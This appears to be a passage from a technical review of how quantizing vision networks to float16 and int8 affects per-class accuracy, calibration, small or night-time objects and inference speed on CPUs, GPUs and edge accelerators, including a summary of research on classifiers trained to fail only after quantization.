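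| Version | Accuracy, % | Classes with a significant change | Images with a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68 | – | – |
| float16 | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| int8, static | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |
| int8, dynamic | 76.10 | 144 | 2,193 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |

Int8 quantization affects classes more evenly than heavy pruning does, but Hooker and colleagues' conclusion that quantization is more even than pruning doesn't hold at every level of pruning. Pruning 30% of the weights gave the same accuracy as static int8 and affected 68 classes, compared with 119 for int8.

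Chance explains part of these counts. At the 5% significance level used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would show a significant change even if compression affected all classes equally. The float16 count is barely above that, while the int8 counts are about 70 and 95 above it.

Chance in training probably also explains most of the changed answers, since separately trained networks disagree on some images even without quantization. The 2,019 images in the float16 row are 4% of the test set, which is a lot for such fine rounding. Nishikawa's raptor classifier changed its answer for only one of 1,882 images in float16. Int8 added only 74 to 174 images to the float16 count.

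The images whose classification changed under pruning were already difficult for the uncompressed network, which classified 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all images. In a study with 85 participants, 44% of these images required telling similar categories apart, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the other images. They were also more likely to show several objects or have a wrong or inadequate label. This is consistent with borderline cases changing first, but the study did not examine images whose classification changed under int8.

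### Individual classes and the choice of calibration images

The choice of calibration images can also affect accuracy on individual classes. In *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023) converted each network 50 times with different random calibration images. For MobileNetV2 in int8, average accuracy was 72.0% with a standard deviation of 0.03 points, but the standard deviation for a single class reached 1.4 points among the ten classes they list.

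They take this as a sign that individual classes are less reliable than the average suggests. But each ImageNet class has only 50 test images, so one image changes a class's accuracy by 2 points. If 1,000 classes vary independently by about 1 point each, their average varies by 1/√1,000, or about 0.03 points. The int8 results therefore show little more than single images switching between right and wrong.

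The effect was larger at 6 bits. Average accuracy fell by 1.8 points compared with int8, while accuracy on one class fell from 94.0% to 85.6%, a difference of about four images, and on another rose from 62.0% to 65.7%. The detector YOLOv5s also became less stable. Its mAP fell from 36.6 at 8 bits to 31.4 at 6 bits, and the standard deviation rose from 0.06 to 0.41.

Yuan and colleagues also filled half of the calibration set with a single class. This did not always improve accuracy on that class, and it changed the accuracy of individual classes while hardly changing the average. Adding pedestrians to the calibration images is therefore not a reliable way to preserve accuracy on pedestrians.

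### Critical and rare classes at 4 bits or fewer

Mistaking a tree for a lamp post does little harm if a self-driving car avoids both, so recognising people and vehicles matters more. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher-aware Quantization for DETR Detectors with Critical-category Objectives*, developed a measure that reflects this. They treat one group of categories as critical and merge the rest into "other", so confusing two of the merged categories does not count as an error.

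Quantizing the weights of DETR, a transformer-based detector, to 4 bits reduced its mAP from 41.9 to 20.9, even though the final layers, which output the classes and boxes, were not quantized. Quantizing those layers makes the detector fail.

| Critical group | Original mAP | mAP with 4-bit weights | Loss, points | Loss, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 39.4 | 20.1 | 19.3 | 49% |
| Vehicle | 43.9 | 23.3 | 20.6 | 47% |
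| Animal | 42.5 | 22.3 | 20.2 | 48% |
| Furniture | 44.7 | 23.7 | 21.0 | 47% |

Losses across the 12 groups differ by only 1.7 points, though Yang and colleagues describe the effect as uneven. People lost the fewest points but the largest share of their original score. The merged "other" category may also count towards every group's score, which would make the groups look more alike than they are.

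To protect a chosen group, Yang and colleagues estimate how much rounding increases the network's error on that group. The increase is roughly proportional to

Σ Δ*ᵢ*² × *gᵢ*²

where Δ*ᵢ* is the rounding error of weight *i*, and *gᵢ* measures how strongly the error on that group responds to a small change in the weight. They then use this estimate to decide which layers need more bits. The same idea could help an engineer choose which layers of an int8 detector to leave in float16, but the 4-bit losses themselves do not predict int8 losses. With the same range, a 4-bit step is about 17 times as large as an 8-bit one.

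Rare classes lose more accuracy after quantization than common ones, according to Chen, Yeh and Yang (2026) in *Toward Multi-Domain and Long-Tailed Quantization via Feature Alignment and Scaling*. They studied 2-bit and 4-bit image classifiers trained on "long-tailed" data, in which a few classes have many examples and the others very few. They write that such networks give rare classes lower confidence than common ones. The greater loss is plausible, since low confidence puts more of the rare examples near a decision boundary.

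The paper's main results do not show how much of the accuracy drop under class imbalance comes from quantization. A 4-bit ResNet-20 trained with the paper's own method scored 81.4% when the largest class had 10 times as many training images as the smallest, and 66.0% when it had 200 times as many. But imbalance also makes floating-point networks less accurate, and these results include no floating-point or int8 network for comparison.

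### Differences between groups of people

Slyman, Kanneganti and colleagues (2024), in *You Never Know*, found no consistent increase in bias against some groups of people when they quantized CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Earlier studies had found that compression often increases such bias. Slyman's team tested eight versions of CLIP, using two 8-bit methods and one 4-bit method. For photographs of people in 52 categories, they compared recall by apparent gender, skin tone and age. They also tested whether image searches returned some groups more often than others.

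Three of the 66 statistical comparisons were significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce. Only one of the 44 comparisons for the 8-bit methods was significant.

Int8 conversion may still harm some groups. The tests looked for a change in the same direction across eight networks, so they could miss one network getting worse for a group while another network got better for it. For one of the 8-bit methods, some 95% confidence intervals for the change in the recall gap were more than 0.3 wide, on a scale where a gap of 1 means finding everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The other 8-bit method is milder than full int8 conversion because it keeps activations in higher precision. The tests also used CLIP, which is not a pedestrian detector. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that quantization always harms the same groups.

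### Small and distant objects

A pedestrian twice as far away is half as wide and half as high in the image. The same error in pixels then costs more overlap. If a box of width *w* moves sideways by *d* pixels, its IoU with the correct box is

IoU = (*w* − *d*) / (*w* + *d*)

A 2-pixel sideways shift in the predicted box reduces the IoU to 0.60 for a pedestrian 8 pixels wide, so the box fails seven of the ten IoU thresholds used in mAP. With the same shift, the box for a pedestrian 40 pixels wide fails only one threshold.

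Distance estimates also become more sensitive to pixel errors as pedestrians get farther away. Some systems use the point where a pedestrian's feet meet the road to estimate the distance. Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road, and one metre spans 20 pixels at a distance of 50 metres. A pedestrian's feet at that distance appear 28 pixels below the horizon, and an error of one pixel can change the estimate by about 1.9 metres. At 20 metres, the same error changes it by only 0.3 metres.

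But rounding can cause a larger pixel error in large boxes than in small ones. YOLOv5 calculates a box's width by multiplying a preset width by a factor that depends on the network's output. If rounding changes that factor by the same percentage for a large box and a small one, both can lose the same share of their overlap with the true box.

Measurements have not established which objects lose more accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tested YOLOv5 on COCO and found that it lost much more accuracy on large objects than on small or medium ones, but their introduction gives small objects as an example of a group that suffers badly. They do not give the number of bits used for the comparison by size, so the result may not apply to int8.

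*A Novel Compression Framework for YOLOv8* (2025) reports scores by object size for aerial-image detectors before and after conversion to TensorRT. The original detector's score fell from 63.0 to 61.8 for large objects and from 41.3 to 41.1 for small ones. A pruned version's score fell from 69.7 to 65.4 for large objects and rose by 0.2 for small ones. At a strict IoU threshold of 0.75, neither version lost more than 0.1 points. These figures compare software rather than float32 with int8, so rounding may not be the cause. Aerial images also tend to contain few large objects, so a few changed boxes could move the large-object score.

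Strict thresholds can miss some position errors. Fan and colleagues point out that a small error in a lane detector's output can bend the end of a detected lane or put a spike in its middle. The usual overlap score can fail to reflect this local damage, even though a car following the lane may steer towards the bend or spike.

### Night, shadow and glare

Conversion to int8 could reduce recall more in darkness than in daylight, even with the same rounding errors, if more pedestrians have confidences just above the detection threshold. Suppose int8 lowers every confidence by 0.03 and the threshold is 0.50. If 2% of pedestrians have a confidence between 0.50 and 0.53 by day and 10% do at night, recall falls by 2 percentage points by day and 10 at night.

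There is little evidence on real night images. Karimov and colleagues tested only artificial noise and blur. Fan and colleagues tested seven lane detectors, each in two sizes, on real road images that included night scenes. Int8 lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by at most 1.3 points over the whole test set. With 8-bit weights and 4-bit activations, some conversion methods made detectors fail almost completely, and one detector's F1 score fell from 75.0 to 0.6.

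They also report results by road condition, but only for low-bit networks. The next table gives the recall, calculated from their counts, of the smaller version of CondLaneNet, one of the lane detectors.

| Condition | Recall, % |
|---|---|
| Normal | 89 |
| Shadow | 71 |
| Night | 61 |
| Glare | 57 |
| No visible line | 37 |

Fan and colleagues label these counts as results for 4-bit weights and activations, but the totals match the F1 scores they give for 8-bit weights and 4-bit activations, so the label is probably wrong. Either way, the counts do not measure how much conversion harms detection at night, because they include no full-precision results for the same conditions. Lanes are harder for any network to see at night. To separate the effect of darkness from that of conversion, a tester has to run both the float32 and the int8 network on day and night images and check whether the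 gap between them is wider at night.

### Confidence calibration and unfamiliar inputs

A network's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Testers often sort the boxes into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where *n*ₖ is the number of boxes in group *k*, and *N* the total. Suppose a float32 detector returns 600 boxes with an average confidence of 0.90, of which 90% are correct, and 400 with an average of 0.60, of which 60% are correct. Its ECE is zero. After conversion, the averages are 0.88 and 0.63, but only 86% and 54% of the boxes are correct. The ECE is now 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.048. The average confidence of all 1,000 boxes is still 0.78, so checking only that number would not reveal the problem.

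Rounding the final scores affects borderline confidences the most. Many detectors convert a raw score *r* into a confidence with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ʳ). If int8 covers raw scores from −12 to 12, one step is about 0.094 and the rounding error is at most 0.047. This can move a confidence of 0.50 by about 0.012, but one of 0.95 by only about 0.002. Earlier layers add further errors.

The studies of individual classes provide little evidence of how calibration changes in practice. Hooker and colleagues compared answers rather than confidences because neural networks' confidences are often poorly calibrated even before conversion. Yuan and colleagues left the quality of confidences for future work. An engineer who relies on calibrated confidences should therefore measure calibration again after conversion.

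Quantization can also affect a monitor that warns of unfamiliar inputs, such as an animal absent from the training images. A simple monitor raises an alarm when the network's highest score is below a limit. Suppose engineers set the limit so that the monitor raises a false alarm for 1% of ordinary images when the network runs in float32. If switching to int8 lowers the scores slightly, false alarms become more frequent, and if it raises them, the monitor may miss more unfamiliar objects.

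Hooker and colleagues found that heavily pruned networks lost more accuracy than unpruned ones on unusual and degraded photographs. These tests did not cover int8 or measure whether a monitor would have raised an alarm.

### Networks trained to fail after conversion

Frank and Ardis (2025), in *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization*, tried to create two networks that are equally accurate before quantization but very different afterwards. Their classifiers distinguish 37 breeds of cats and dogs. For each image, a separate, smaller network sets the number of bits for each layer's activations, from a minimum of 3, 4 or 5 up to 10. Ordinary dynamic quantization adapts only the range to each input, not the number of bits.

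Starting from one trained classifier, they made two copies and trained each together with its own bit-choosing network:

- They trained the robust copy to give the same answer after quantization as before.
- They trained the fragile copy to give a different answer after quantization.

They also trained both copies to keep matching the original classifier at full precision. Both bit-choosing networks had to use the same total number of bits for every image, so the fragile copy could not fail simply because it got fewer bits.

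The best-matched pair used ResNet18. At full precision, the robust copy scored 88.17% and the fragile one 88.09%. After quantization to an average of about 6.5 bits, the robust copy lost 0.2 points and the fragile one lost 24.4. A RegNetX pair scored 86.21% and 86.07% at full precision. After quantization to an average of about 8.4 bits, the robust copy lost nothing and the fragile one lost 19.7 points.

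Frank and Ardis report that their fragile networks lost 10 to 65 points of accuracy after quantization. The networks that lost close to 65 points were already 2 to 3 points less accurate than their robust copies at full precision, so an ordinary accuracy test might have raised suspicion. Some attempts to create a fragile network failed. One network scored only 19% before quantization, and several others lost less than 1 point after it.

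Frank and Ardis swapped the bit-choosing networks of the ResNet18 pair to find out whether the network or the choice of bits caused the failure. They also tried random bit choices with the same total. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Choice of bits | Original network | Robust copy | Fragile copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the robust pair | 87.92 | 87.95 | 87.08 |
| Random | 87.79 | 88.06 | 82.50 |
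| From the fragile pair | 87.68 | 87.71 | 63.70 |

The full failure occurred only when the fragile copy used its own bit-choosing network. The original network, which had not been trained to be fragile, lost less than half a point with any of the three choices.

In the fragile ResNet18, the damage began about three quarters of the way through the network. Quantization turned an extra 15% to 20% of activations in two late layers to zero or nearly zero. This resembles the outlier problem in ordinary int8 networks. Quantizing just one critical layer caused a large loss, so leaving that layer in full precision might prevent it.

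The experiment proves that a network that is accurate at full precision can fail in this way after conversion. It does not show that such failures are common, because Frank and Ardis trained the networks to fail. Ordinary int8 conversion also gives every image the same number of bits. The result matters most to a company that buys a trained network from a supplier it doesn't fully trust, since someone could hide a weakness that no float32 accuracy test would find.

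Frank and Ardis also looked for warning signs before quantization. At full precision, the fragile ResNet18 was often slightly less accurate than the robust one on blurred, noisy, rotated or otherwise altered images. These small differences came from a single pair of networks, so testing the quantized network directly is a much safer check.

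## How much faster does the converted network run on CPUs, GPUs and edge accelerators?

On CPUs, int8 networks have mostly run between 1.3 and 5.6 times as fast as float32 networks, while float16 has saved little or no time. On GPUs, float16 provides most of the speedup and int8 adds little more. Some edge accelerators run only int8, so using float16 requires a different chip.

### Why a quarter of the bits does not mean a quarter of the time

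To run a layer, a chip does arithmetic and moves data between memory and its arithmetic circuits. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two roughly sets the layer's running time. A layer is compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer and memory-bound if moving the data does.

A hypothetical chip does 500 billion float32 multiply-adds per second and moves 20 gigabytes of data per second. A layer reads an array of 160 × 160 positions with 64 channels and writes another of the same size. Together the two arrays fill 13.1 megabytes in float32. An ordinary 3 × 3 convolution needs 944 million multiply-adds, and a depthwise one needs only 15 million. The table gives the times in milliseconds, assuming int8 arithmetic is four times as fast as float32.

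| Layer | float32 arithmetic | float32 data | int8 arithmetic | int8 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 1.89 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Depthwise convolution | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Both layers become four times as fast, the ordinary convolution because its arithmetic is faster and the depthwise one because it moves less data. On a chip whose int8 arithmetic is no faster than float32, the ordinary convolution would still take 1.89 milliseconds.

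Whether int8 arithmetic is faster than float32 depends on the chip's instructions. Many Intel and AMD CPUs have AVX2, a set of instructions that process 256 bits at a time. These CPUs can usually multiply eight pairs of float32 numbers and add the products to running totals with one instruction. With int8, one instruction multiplies 32 pairs, but adding up the products in 32 bits takes two more. That makes about 10.7 multiply-adds per instruction, only 1.3 times as many as in float32. Newer CPUs have an extension called VNNI, which does all 32 multiply-adds in one instruction, four times as many as in float32. Most of these CPUs cannot calculate in float16, so the software converts float16 numbers to float32 first.

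The software also needs efficient code for the format. LiteRT has no optimized code for 16-bit integers, so converting the classifier ResNet-18 from float32 to 16-bit integers made it at least ten times slower on an Android tablet. Gherasim and García Sánchez measured an increase from 79 to 791 milliseconds on one CPU core, and from 1.2 to 882 milliseconds on the tablet's AI accelerator.

Converting between number formats inside the network also takes time. If the ordinary convolution above runs in int8 while its neighbours run in float32, the chip has to read 6.6 megabytes and write 1.6 to convert the incoming array, which takes 0.41 milliseconds. Converting the result back takes just as long, so the layer needs 1.29 milliseconds instead of 0.47. Most of this delay disappears if the software can merge the conversions with neighbouring layers. The software could not merge all of them in Nishikawa's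 retrained raptor classifier, which ran more slowly in int8 than in float16.

If an accelerator cannot perform an operation, the software usually runs it on the CPU. This operator fallback requires sending data from the accelerator to the CPU and often back again. Gherasim and García Sánchez found that dynamic quantization, which calculates activation ranges while the network runs, forced such transfers on their tablet. ResNet-18 took 37 milliseconds on the accelerator with dynamic quantization and 0.6 milliseconds with static int8.

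### The stages that conversion leaves alone

Lower precision speeds up only the network. Suppose a detection pipeline takes 40 milliseconds, 10 of them for preparing the image and post-processing. If conversion makes the network twice as fast, its 30 milliseconds become 15 and the total drops to 25. The pipeline is then 1.6 times as fast, not twice as fast. In general,

new total = other stages + network time / speed-up of the network

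Even if the network took no time to run, the other 10 milliseconds would remain, so speeding up the network can never make this pipeline more than four times as fast. This limit is an example of Amdahl's law.

In *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware*, Ahsani and Khalaj (2025) timed each stage of a system that watches for drivers who yawn, use a phone or close their eyes. Its network ran in int8 on two small computers.

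| Stage | Raspberry Pi 5 CPU, ms | Coral board with Edge TPU, ms |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing and decoding the image | 6 | 6 |
| Resizing and scaling | 4 | 4 |
| Network | 38 | 22 |
| Post-processing | 5 | 5 |
| Display and logging | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 57 | 40 |

The network ran 1.7 times as fast on the Edge TPU, but the whole system only 1.4 times as fast.

Other stages of a system can take longer than the neural network. Rey, Bernardos and colleagues (2025), in *A Performance Analysis of You Only Look Once Models for Deployment*, sent live video from a drone's ground station to a Jetson Orin Nano and returned the detections. Int8 cut the processing time of the detector YOLOv8s from 47.2 to 20.6 milliseconds, making it 2.3 times as fast. The full round trip fell from 73.2 to 44.3 milliseconds, making it 1.65 times as fast. They also sent video from Madrid to a data-centre GPU in London, where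 detection took 6.8 milliseconds but communication added 341 milliseconds.

### CPUs

The October 2026 study *Quantized Edge Inference of a Self-Supervised SAR-Optical Encoder on Commodity x86 Hardware* compares formats on three Intel CPUs. Its network is a vision transformer that turns a satellite image into a list of 384 numbers for other programs to use. The researchers processed one image at a time with OpenVINO, Intel's software for running neural networks. The times for the Celeron were calculated from ratios and throughput in the study.

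| CPU | float32, ms | int8, ms | int8 speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeron N5105, without AVX2 | about 220 | about 150 | 1.45 |
| Core i3-9100T, with AVX2 | 33.8 | 26.6 | 1.27 |
| Core i7-14700HX, with AVX2 and VNNI | 31.7 | 20.8 | 1.53 |

Float16 was no faster than float32 on any device tested, and on the i3 it was slightly slower, at 35.7 milliseconds. Int8 had no measurable effect on accuracy. The score was 54.9 in float32 and 55.0 in int8, which is less than the difference between random seeds.

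The i3's speed-up of 1.27 is close to the 1.3 expected from counting instructions. The i7 ran at almost the same speed as the i3 in float32 but was clearly faster in int8, which the researchers attribute to VNNI. This is plausible, but the two machines differ in other ways, and the i7's float32 time has a margin of error of 3.8 milliseconds. The i7's speed-up is far below the theoretical factor of four, probably because parts of a transformer, such as softmax, usually stay in floating point.

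The researchers suggest that the Celeron gained more than the i3 because the network is memory-bound and int8 weights are smaller. That can explain only a small part of the gain. A vision transformer of this size has about 22 million weights, or 88 megabytes in float32, and reading them at 10 gigabytes per second takes about 9 of the 220 milliseconds. A more likely reason is that the Celeron has no combined multiply-add instruction for float32, so it needs two instructions where the i3 needs one. Switching to int8 therefore cuts the instruction count by a factor of about 2.7 on the Celeron, compared with 1.3 on the i3.

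Phone CPUs can gain much more. Gherasim and García Sánchez ran the five sizes of YOLOv8 on all eight cores of their tablet's CPU and found int8 3.9 to 5.6 times as fast as float32. Recent Arm processors can multiply and add 16 or 32 pairs of int8 numbers with one instruction, but only four pairs of float32 numbers. Using eight cores instead of one also helped int8 more, making ResNet-50 3.4 times as fast, compared with 2.1 times in float32. Float16 brought no consistent gain because LiteRT converts the weights back to float32 on a CPU.

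Google says that full int8 conversion in LiteRT makes a network more than three times as fast, and dynamic quantization two to three times as fast. These figures fit the tablet but overstate the speed-up on the three Intel machines, which ran different software and a different kind of network.

On a Raspberry Pi 4, the repaired int8 version of the cucumber detector ran only 1.37 times as fast as the float32 version. Rey and colleagues tried float16 and int8 on a Raspberry Pi 5 with NCNN, a program for running networks on phones and small boards. Neither format was faster, and accuracy fell noticeably. They attribute this to limited software support for these formats. The board itself is probably not the cause, since Ahsani and Khalaj ran an int8 network on a Raspberry Pi 5.

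### GPUs

Rey and colleagues trained two sizes of YOLOv8 to find a small ground robot in pictures taken by an indoor drone. They ran each detector in TensorRT on two Jetson boards.

| Board and detector | float32, images/s | float16, images/s | int8, images/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano, YOLOv8n | 37.0 | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| Orin Nano, YOLOv8s | 27.0 | 37.9 | 41.2 |
| Orin NX, YOLOv8n | 52.2 | 58.8 | 65.8 |
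| Orin NX, YOLOv8s | 35.7 | 48.2 | 56.3 |

Float16 was 8% to 13% faster than float32 for YOLOv8n and 35% to 40% faster for the larger YOLOv8s. Small networks probably gain less because they leave much of the GPU idle, and starting each layer takes the same time in any format. Int8 was 9% to 17% faster than float16.

Float16 left mAP unchanged or slightly higher, but int8 lowered it from 86.1 to 79.7 for YOLOv8s and from 84.2 to 71.9 for YOLOv8n. Rey and colleagues nevertheless write that int8 saves energy without a significant loss of accuracy, and they recommend YOLOv8n in int8 on the Orin NX for critical real-time tracking. For a camera that delivers 30 images per second, YOLOv8s in float16 would be fast enough on the same board, and its mAP would be 14 points higher.

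On other GPUs, int8 also gave little or no speedup over float16. YOLO12 ran faster in float16 than in int8 on a desktop graphics card, and the fruit detectors were about equally fast in both formats on a Jetson. On the tablet's GPU, ResNet-50 took 14.9 milliseconds in float32 mode and 8.1 in float16 mode. The int8 version of the file took 8.4 milliseconds in float16 mode.

In *Quantized Edge Inference of a Self-Supervised SAR-Optical Encoder on Commodity x86 Hardware*, int8 was the slowest format on the small GPUs built into the Celeron and the i3. The Celeron's GPU took about 50 milliseconds in float16, less than a quarter of the CPU's time, and used 0.54 joules per image compared with the CPU's 3.01. On the i3, however, the GPU was hardly faster than the CPU in float32, so int8 on the CPU was fastest.

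### Accelerators in phones

Many phone chips also contain a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for the calculations in neural networks. Unlike the GPU, the NPU in the tablet tested by Gherasim and García Sánchez gained a lot from int8. YOLOv8n ran 1.7 times as fast in int8 as in float16, and YOLOv8x, the largest version, ran 3.0 times as fast.

They prefer int8 for the ResNet classifiers but float16 for the YOLO detectors, because YOLOv8 loses so much accuracy in int8. The float32 files ran about as fast on the NPU as the float16 files. This NPU calculates only in integers and float16, so the software must have converted the float32 numbers.

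### The Edge TPU

Google designed the Edge TPU to do four trillion int8 operations per second on about two watts. It has no floating-point arithmetic, supports a limited list of operations and has only about 8 megabytes of on-chip memory.

*Deep Learning on Edge TPUs* (Sun and Kist, 2021) converted 18 standard image classifiers to see which operations the chip could run. Three of the classifiers show the possible outcomes.

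| Network | Operations in total | Operations on the Edge TPU | Fills the chip's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 72 | 72 | no |
| ResNet50 | 77 | 77 | yes |
| Xception | 128 | 11 | no |

Xception has an unsupported operation near the start, so almost all of the network ran on the CPU. Google has updated the list of supported operations many times, so an engineer should check the current compiler's report for each network. Ahsani and Khalaj did this for their driver-monitoring network and warn that running part of a network on the CPU can make the time per image longer and unpredictable.

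If a network's weights do not fit into the chip's memory, the computer has to send the rest again for every image. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Deep Learning Object Detection Models* (Alqahtani, Cheema and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of this case but does not analyse it. They plugged an Edge TPU into the USB port of three generations of Raspberry Pi. The 27.6-megabyte YOLOv8m file exceeds the chip's memory by about 20 megabytes. The Pi 3 has USB 2.0, which carries at most 60 megabytes per second, so sending the excess takes at least 330 milliseconds. The faster USB ports of the Pi 4 and Pi 5 can send it in about 40 milliseconds. The measured times per image were 770 milliseconds on the Pi 3, 112 on the Pi 4 and 97 on the Pi 5.

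Alqahtani and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine devices. Each device ran a small web service that received an image and returned the detections. The measured times include all the work on the device but not the transmission over the network. The table gives the times for four of the detectors, in milliseconds per image. The Hailo-8 is another accelerator for the Raspberry Pi.

| Device | SSD MobileNet V1 | EfficientDet-Lite2 | YOLOv8n | YOLOv8m |
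|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5, CPU only | 93 | 380 | 316 | 1,348 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Edge TPU | 10 | 139 | 21 | 97 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-8 | 89 | 147 | 76 | 240 |
| Jetson Nano | 52 | 129 | 104 | 509 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 22 | 29 | 16 | 50 |

YOLOv8n ran 15 times as fast on the Edge TPU as on the CPU, but the YOLOv8 detectors received images of 320 × 320 pixels on the Edge TPU instead of 640 × 640, which cuts the arithmetic to about a quarter. Adjusted for this, the speed-up is nearer to four. YOLOv8n's mAP fell from 31 on the CPU to 16 on the Edge TPU. Since both the image size and the precision changed, the results do not show how much of the loss came from int8.

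The other two detectors allow a fairer comparison because they had the same input size, software and mAP on both chips. The Edge TPU made SSD MobileNet V1 9 times as fast and EfficientDet-Lite2 2.7 times as fast. This gain comes from the chip rather than from lower precision. The CPU version of SSD MobileNet V1 was probably already in int8, since its file is 7 megabytes for about 7 million weights.

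With the Hailo-8, every detector took at least 76 milliseconds, and SSD MobileNet V1 was hardly faster than on the CPU alone. A large fixed delay outside the accelerator, such as from image handling or the web service, would explain this. Unlike the Edge TPU, the Hailo-8 ran YOLOv8 at full image size with no loss of mAP.

### One detector on several types of accelerator

In *A Controlled Benchmark of Edge AI Accelerators for Traffic Object Detection*, a master's thesis from the University of Turku, Shrestha (2026) tried to run one int8 detector on four types of chip. Shrestha trained the detector, EfficientDet-Lite2, to find cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and other objects in road scenes. It ran on an Edge TPU, an NPU and an FPGA, but all four attempts to convert it for the Jetson Nano failed, so the Nano ran YOLOv4 in float16 instead.

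| Board | Type of chip | Network only, ms | Whole pipeline, ms | Energy per image, J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coral Dev Board Mini | Edge TPU | 327 | 376 | 0.56 |
| Khadas VIM3 | NPU | 1,374 | 1,407 | 3.84 |
| AMD Kria KV260 | FPGA | 193 | 335 | 1.84 |
| Jetson Nano (YOLOv4) | GPU | 210 | 231 | 1.54 |

None of the boards comes close to the ten images per second that the SMIRK braking system requires.

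Manufacturers advertise accelerators by their peak speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS). The VIM3's NPU is rated at 5 TOPS and the Edge TPU at 4, yet the NPU took 4.2 times as long. Both ran far below their peak speeds. In 327 milliseconds, a chip running at 4 TOPS would do 1.3 trillion operations, about 60 times as many as YOLO26s needs for one image. The NPU's result also depends on the software, since Shrestha used an open-source driver because the vendor's tools did not support several of the detector's operations.

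The FPGA ran the network fastest, but its CPU then needed another 143 milliseconds, mostly to calculate the boxes and remove duplicates. On the Edge TPU and the NPU, the "network only" time includes removing duplicates, so only the times for the whole pipeline are comparable.

The FPGA's speed is of little use because the detector's mAP@0.5 on it was 2.3, compared with 24.0 for an int8 version on an ordinary CPU. AMD's software for this chip allows only one scale per array, and the scale must be a power of two, such as 1/64 or 1/128. The chip can then rescale numbers by shifting bits, but the quantization steps can be almost twice as coarse as necessary. Shrestha traces the drop in accuracy to the part of the detection head that assigns the classes. Using more calibration images did not solve the problem.

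The Jetson Nano would not have gained from int8 even if the conversion had worked, since its GPU generation has no fast int8 arithmetic. This is another reason to doubt the int8 results that Jabbar and colleagues reported for the same board.

### Which formats current chips support

The next table shows which formats each type of chip can use for arithmetic. "Slow" means the chip can use the format but needs extra instructions for it.

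| Chip | float16 | int8 | 8-bit and 4-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel CPU with AVX2 only | no | slow | no |
| Intel CPU with AVX2 and VNNI | no | yes | no |
| Jetson Nano | yes | slow | no |
| Jetson Orin Nano and Orin NX | yes | yes | no |
| Jetson Thor | yes | yes | yes |
| Edge TPU | no | yes | no |

NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots released in 2025, supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating point mainly for large language models. The common 8-bit version has four exponent bits and three fraction bits. The gaps between the values it can represent grow with the size of the number, so an outlier does not cause small values to be rounded to zero, as it can in int8, but large values are rounded very coarsely. If the cucumber detector's output used this format, it could hold a confidence of 0.85 alongside coordinates of up to 640, but neighbouring coordinates near 640 would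 be about 46 pixels apart. The 4-bit version has only 15 different values, so it needs a separate scale for every small group of numbers. None of the detector benchmarks above tested either format.

Coral is now the name of two kinds of chip, and the older products contain the Edge TPU. Coral's *dev board* page lists the original board as available in the United States, most of the European Union and several other countries, and Shrestha found the Dev Board Mini on sale in 2026 for about €92. Google archived its Linux driver for the plug-in cards in April 2026, so buyers of those cards should check that a driver exists for their version of Linux.

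The newer products contain the Coral NPU, an open-source design. According to Google's list of Coral news, Google Research and the chip maker Synaptics launched a next-generation Coral Dev Board in March 2026. *神經處理單元之編譯器探討（１）* (Tung, 2026) reported in November that the Coralboard SL was on sale but the smaller Coralboard SR was not yet available. The Coral NPU is designed to perform 512 billion operations per second on about 6 milliwatts, for devices such as earphones and smart glasses. That is an eighth of the Edge TPU's peak speed at a tiny fraction of its power. The new chip also uses a different compiler, so Edge TPU benchmarks do not predict how fast a detector will run on it.

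### When two published speed-ups are not comparable

A speed-up measures the effect of precision only if nothing else changed. On a Raspberry Pi 5, the detector YOLOv8n in float32 with 640 × 640 images took 316 milliseconds in tests by Alqahtani and colleagues but 118 milliseconds in tests by Rey and colleagues. The first team used PyTorch and timed a whole web service, while the second used NCNN and timed the network alone. Comparing the 316 milliseconds with an int8 time from NCNN would overstate the gain from int8, because part of the difference would come from the software and the timing method.

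The difference is reversed on the Jetson Orin Nano, where YOLOv8n took 16 milliseconds in the web service but 25 in float16 when Rey and colleagues timed only the network. Their board drew less than 9 of a possible 15 watts, so it may have been in a power-saving mode, which lowers the clock speed. The precision used by Alqahtani and colleagues is also unclear. They refer to float16 on this board, but their 105-megabyte YOLOv8m file has four bytes for each of its 26 million weights, which suggests float32.

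New software can change the int8 speed-up even when the network and chip stay the same. In *Quantized Edge Inference of a Self-Supervised SAR-Optical Encoder on Commodity x86 Hardware*, another release of OpenVINO made float32 5% faster and int8 12% slower on the i7 laptop. Together, these changes would reduce the speed-up from 1.53 to about 1.3, almost the same as on the i3 without VNNI.

The size of a speed-up depends heavily on the baseline. Gherasim and García Sánchez report that YOLOv8x ran 298 times as fast in int8 on the NPU as in float32 on a single CPU core. Compared with int8 on all eight cores, the NPU was about 22 times as fast.

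Benchmarks also usually leave out the first runs, which can be much slower. The VIM3 in Shrestha's tests took about 9.3 seconds for its first image and 1.4 seconds for each later one. A system that must detect pedestrians as soon as it starts would need to run the network on a few test images first.

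## Does a lower average latency mean that deadlines are met?

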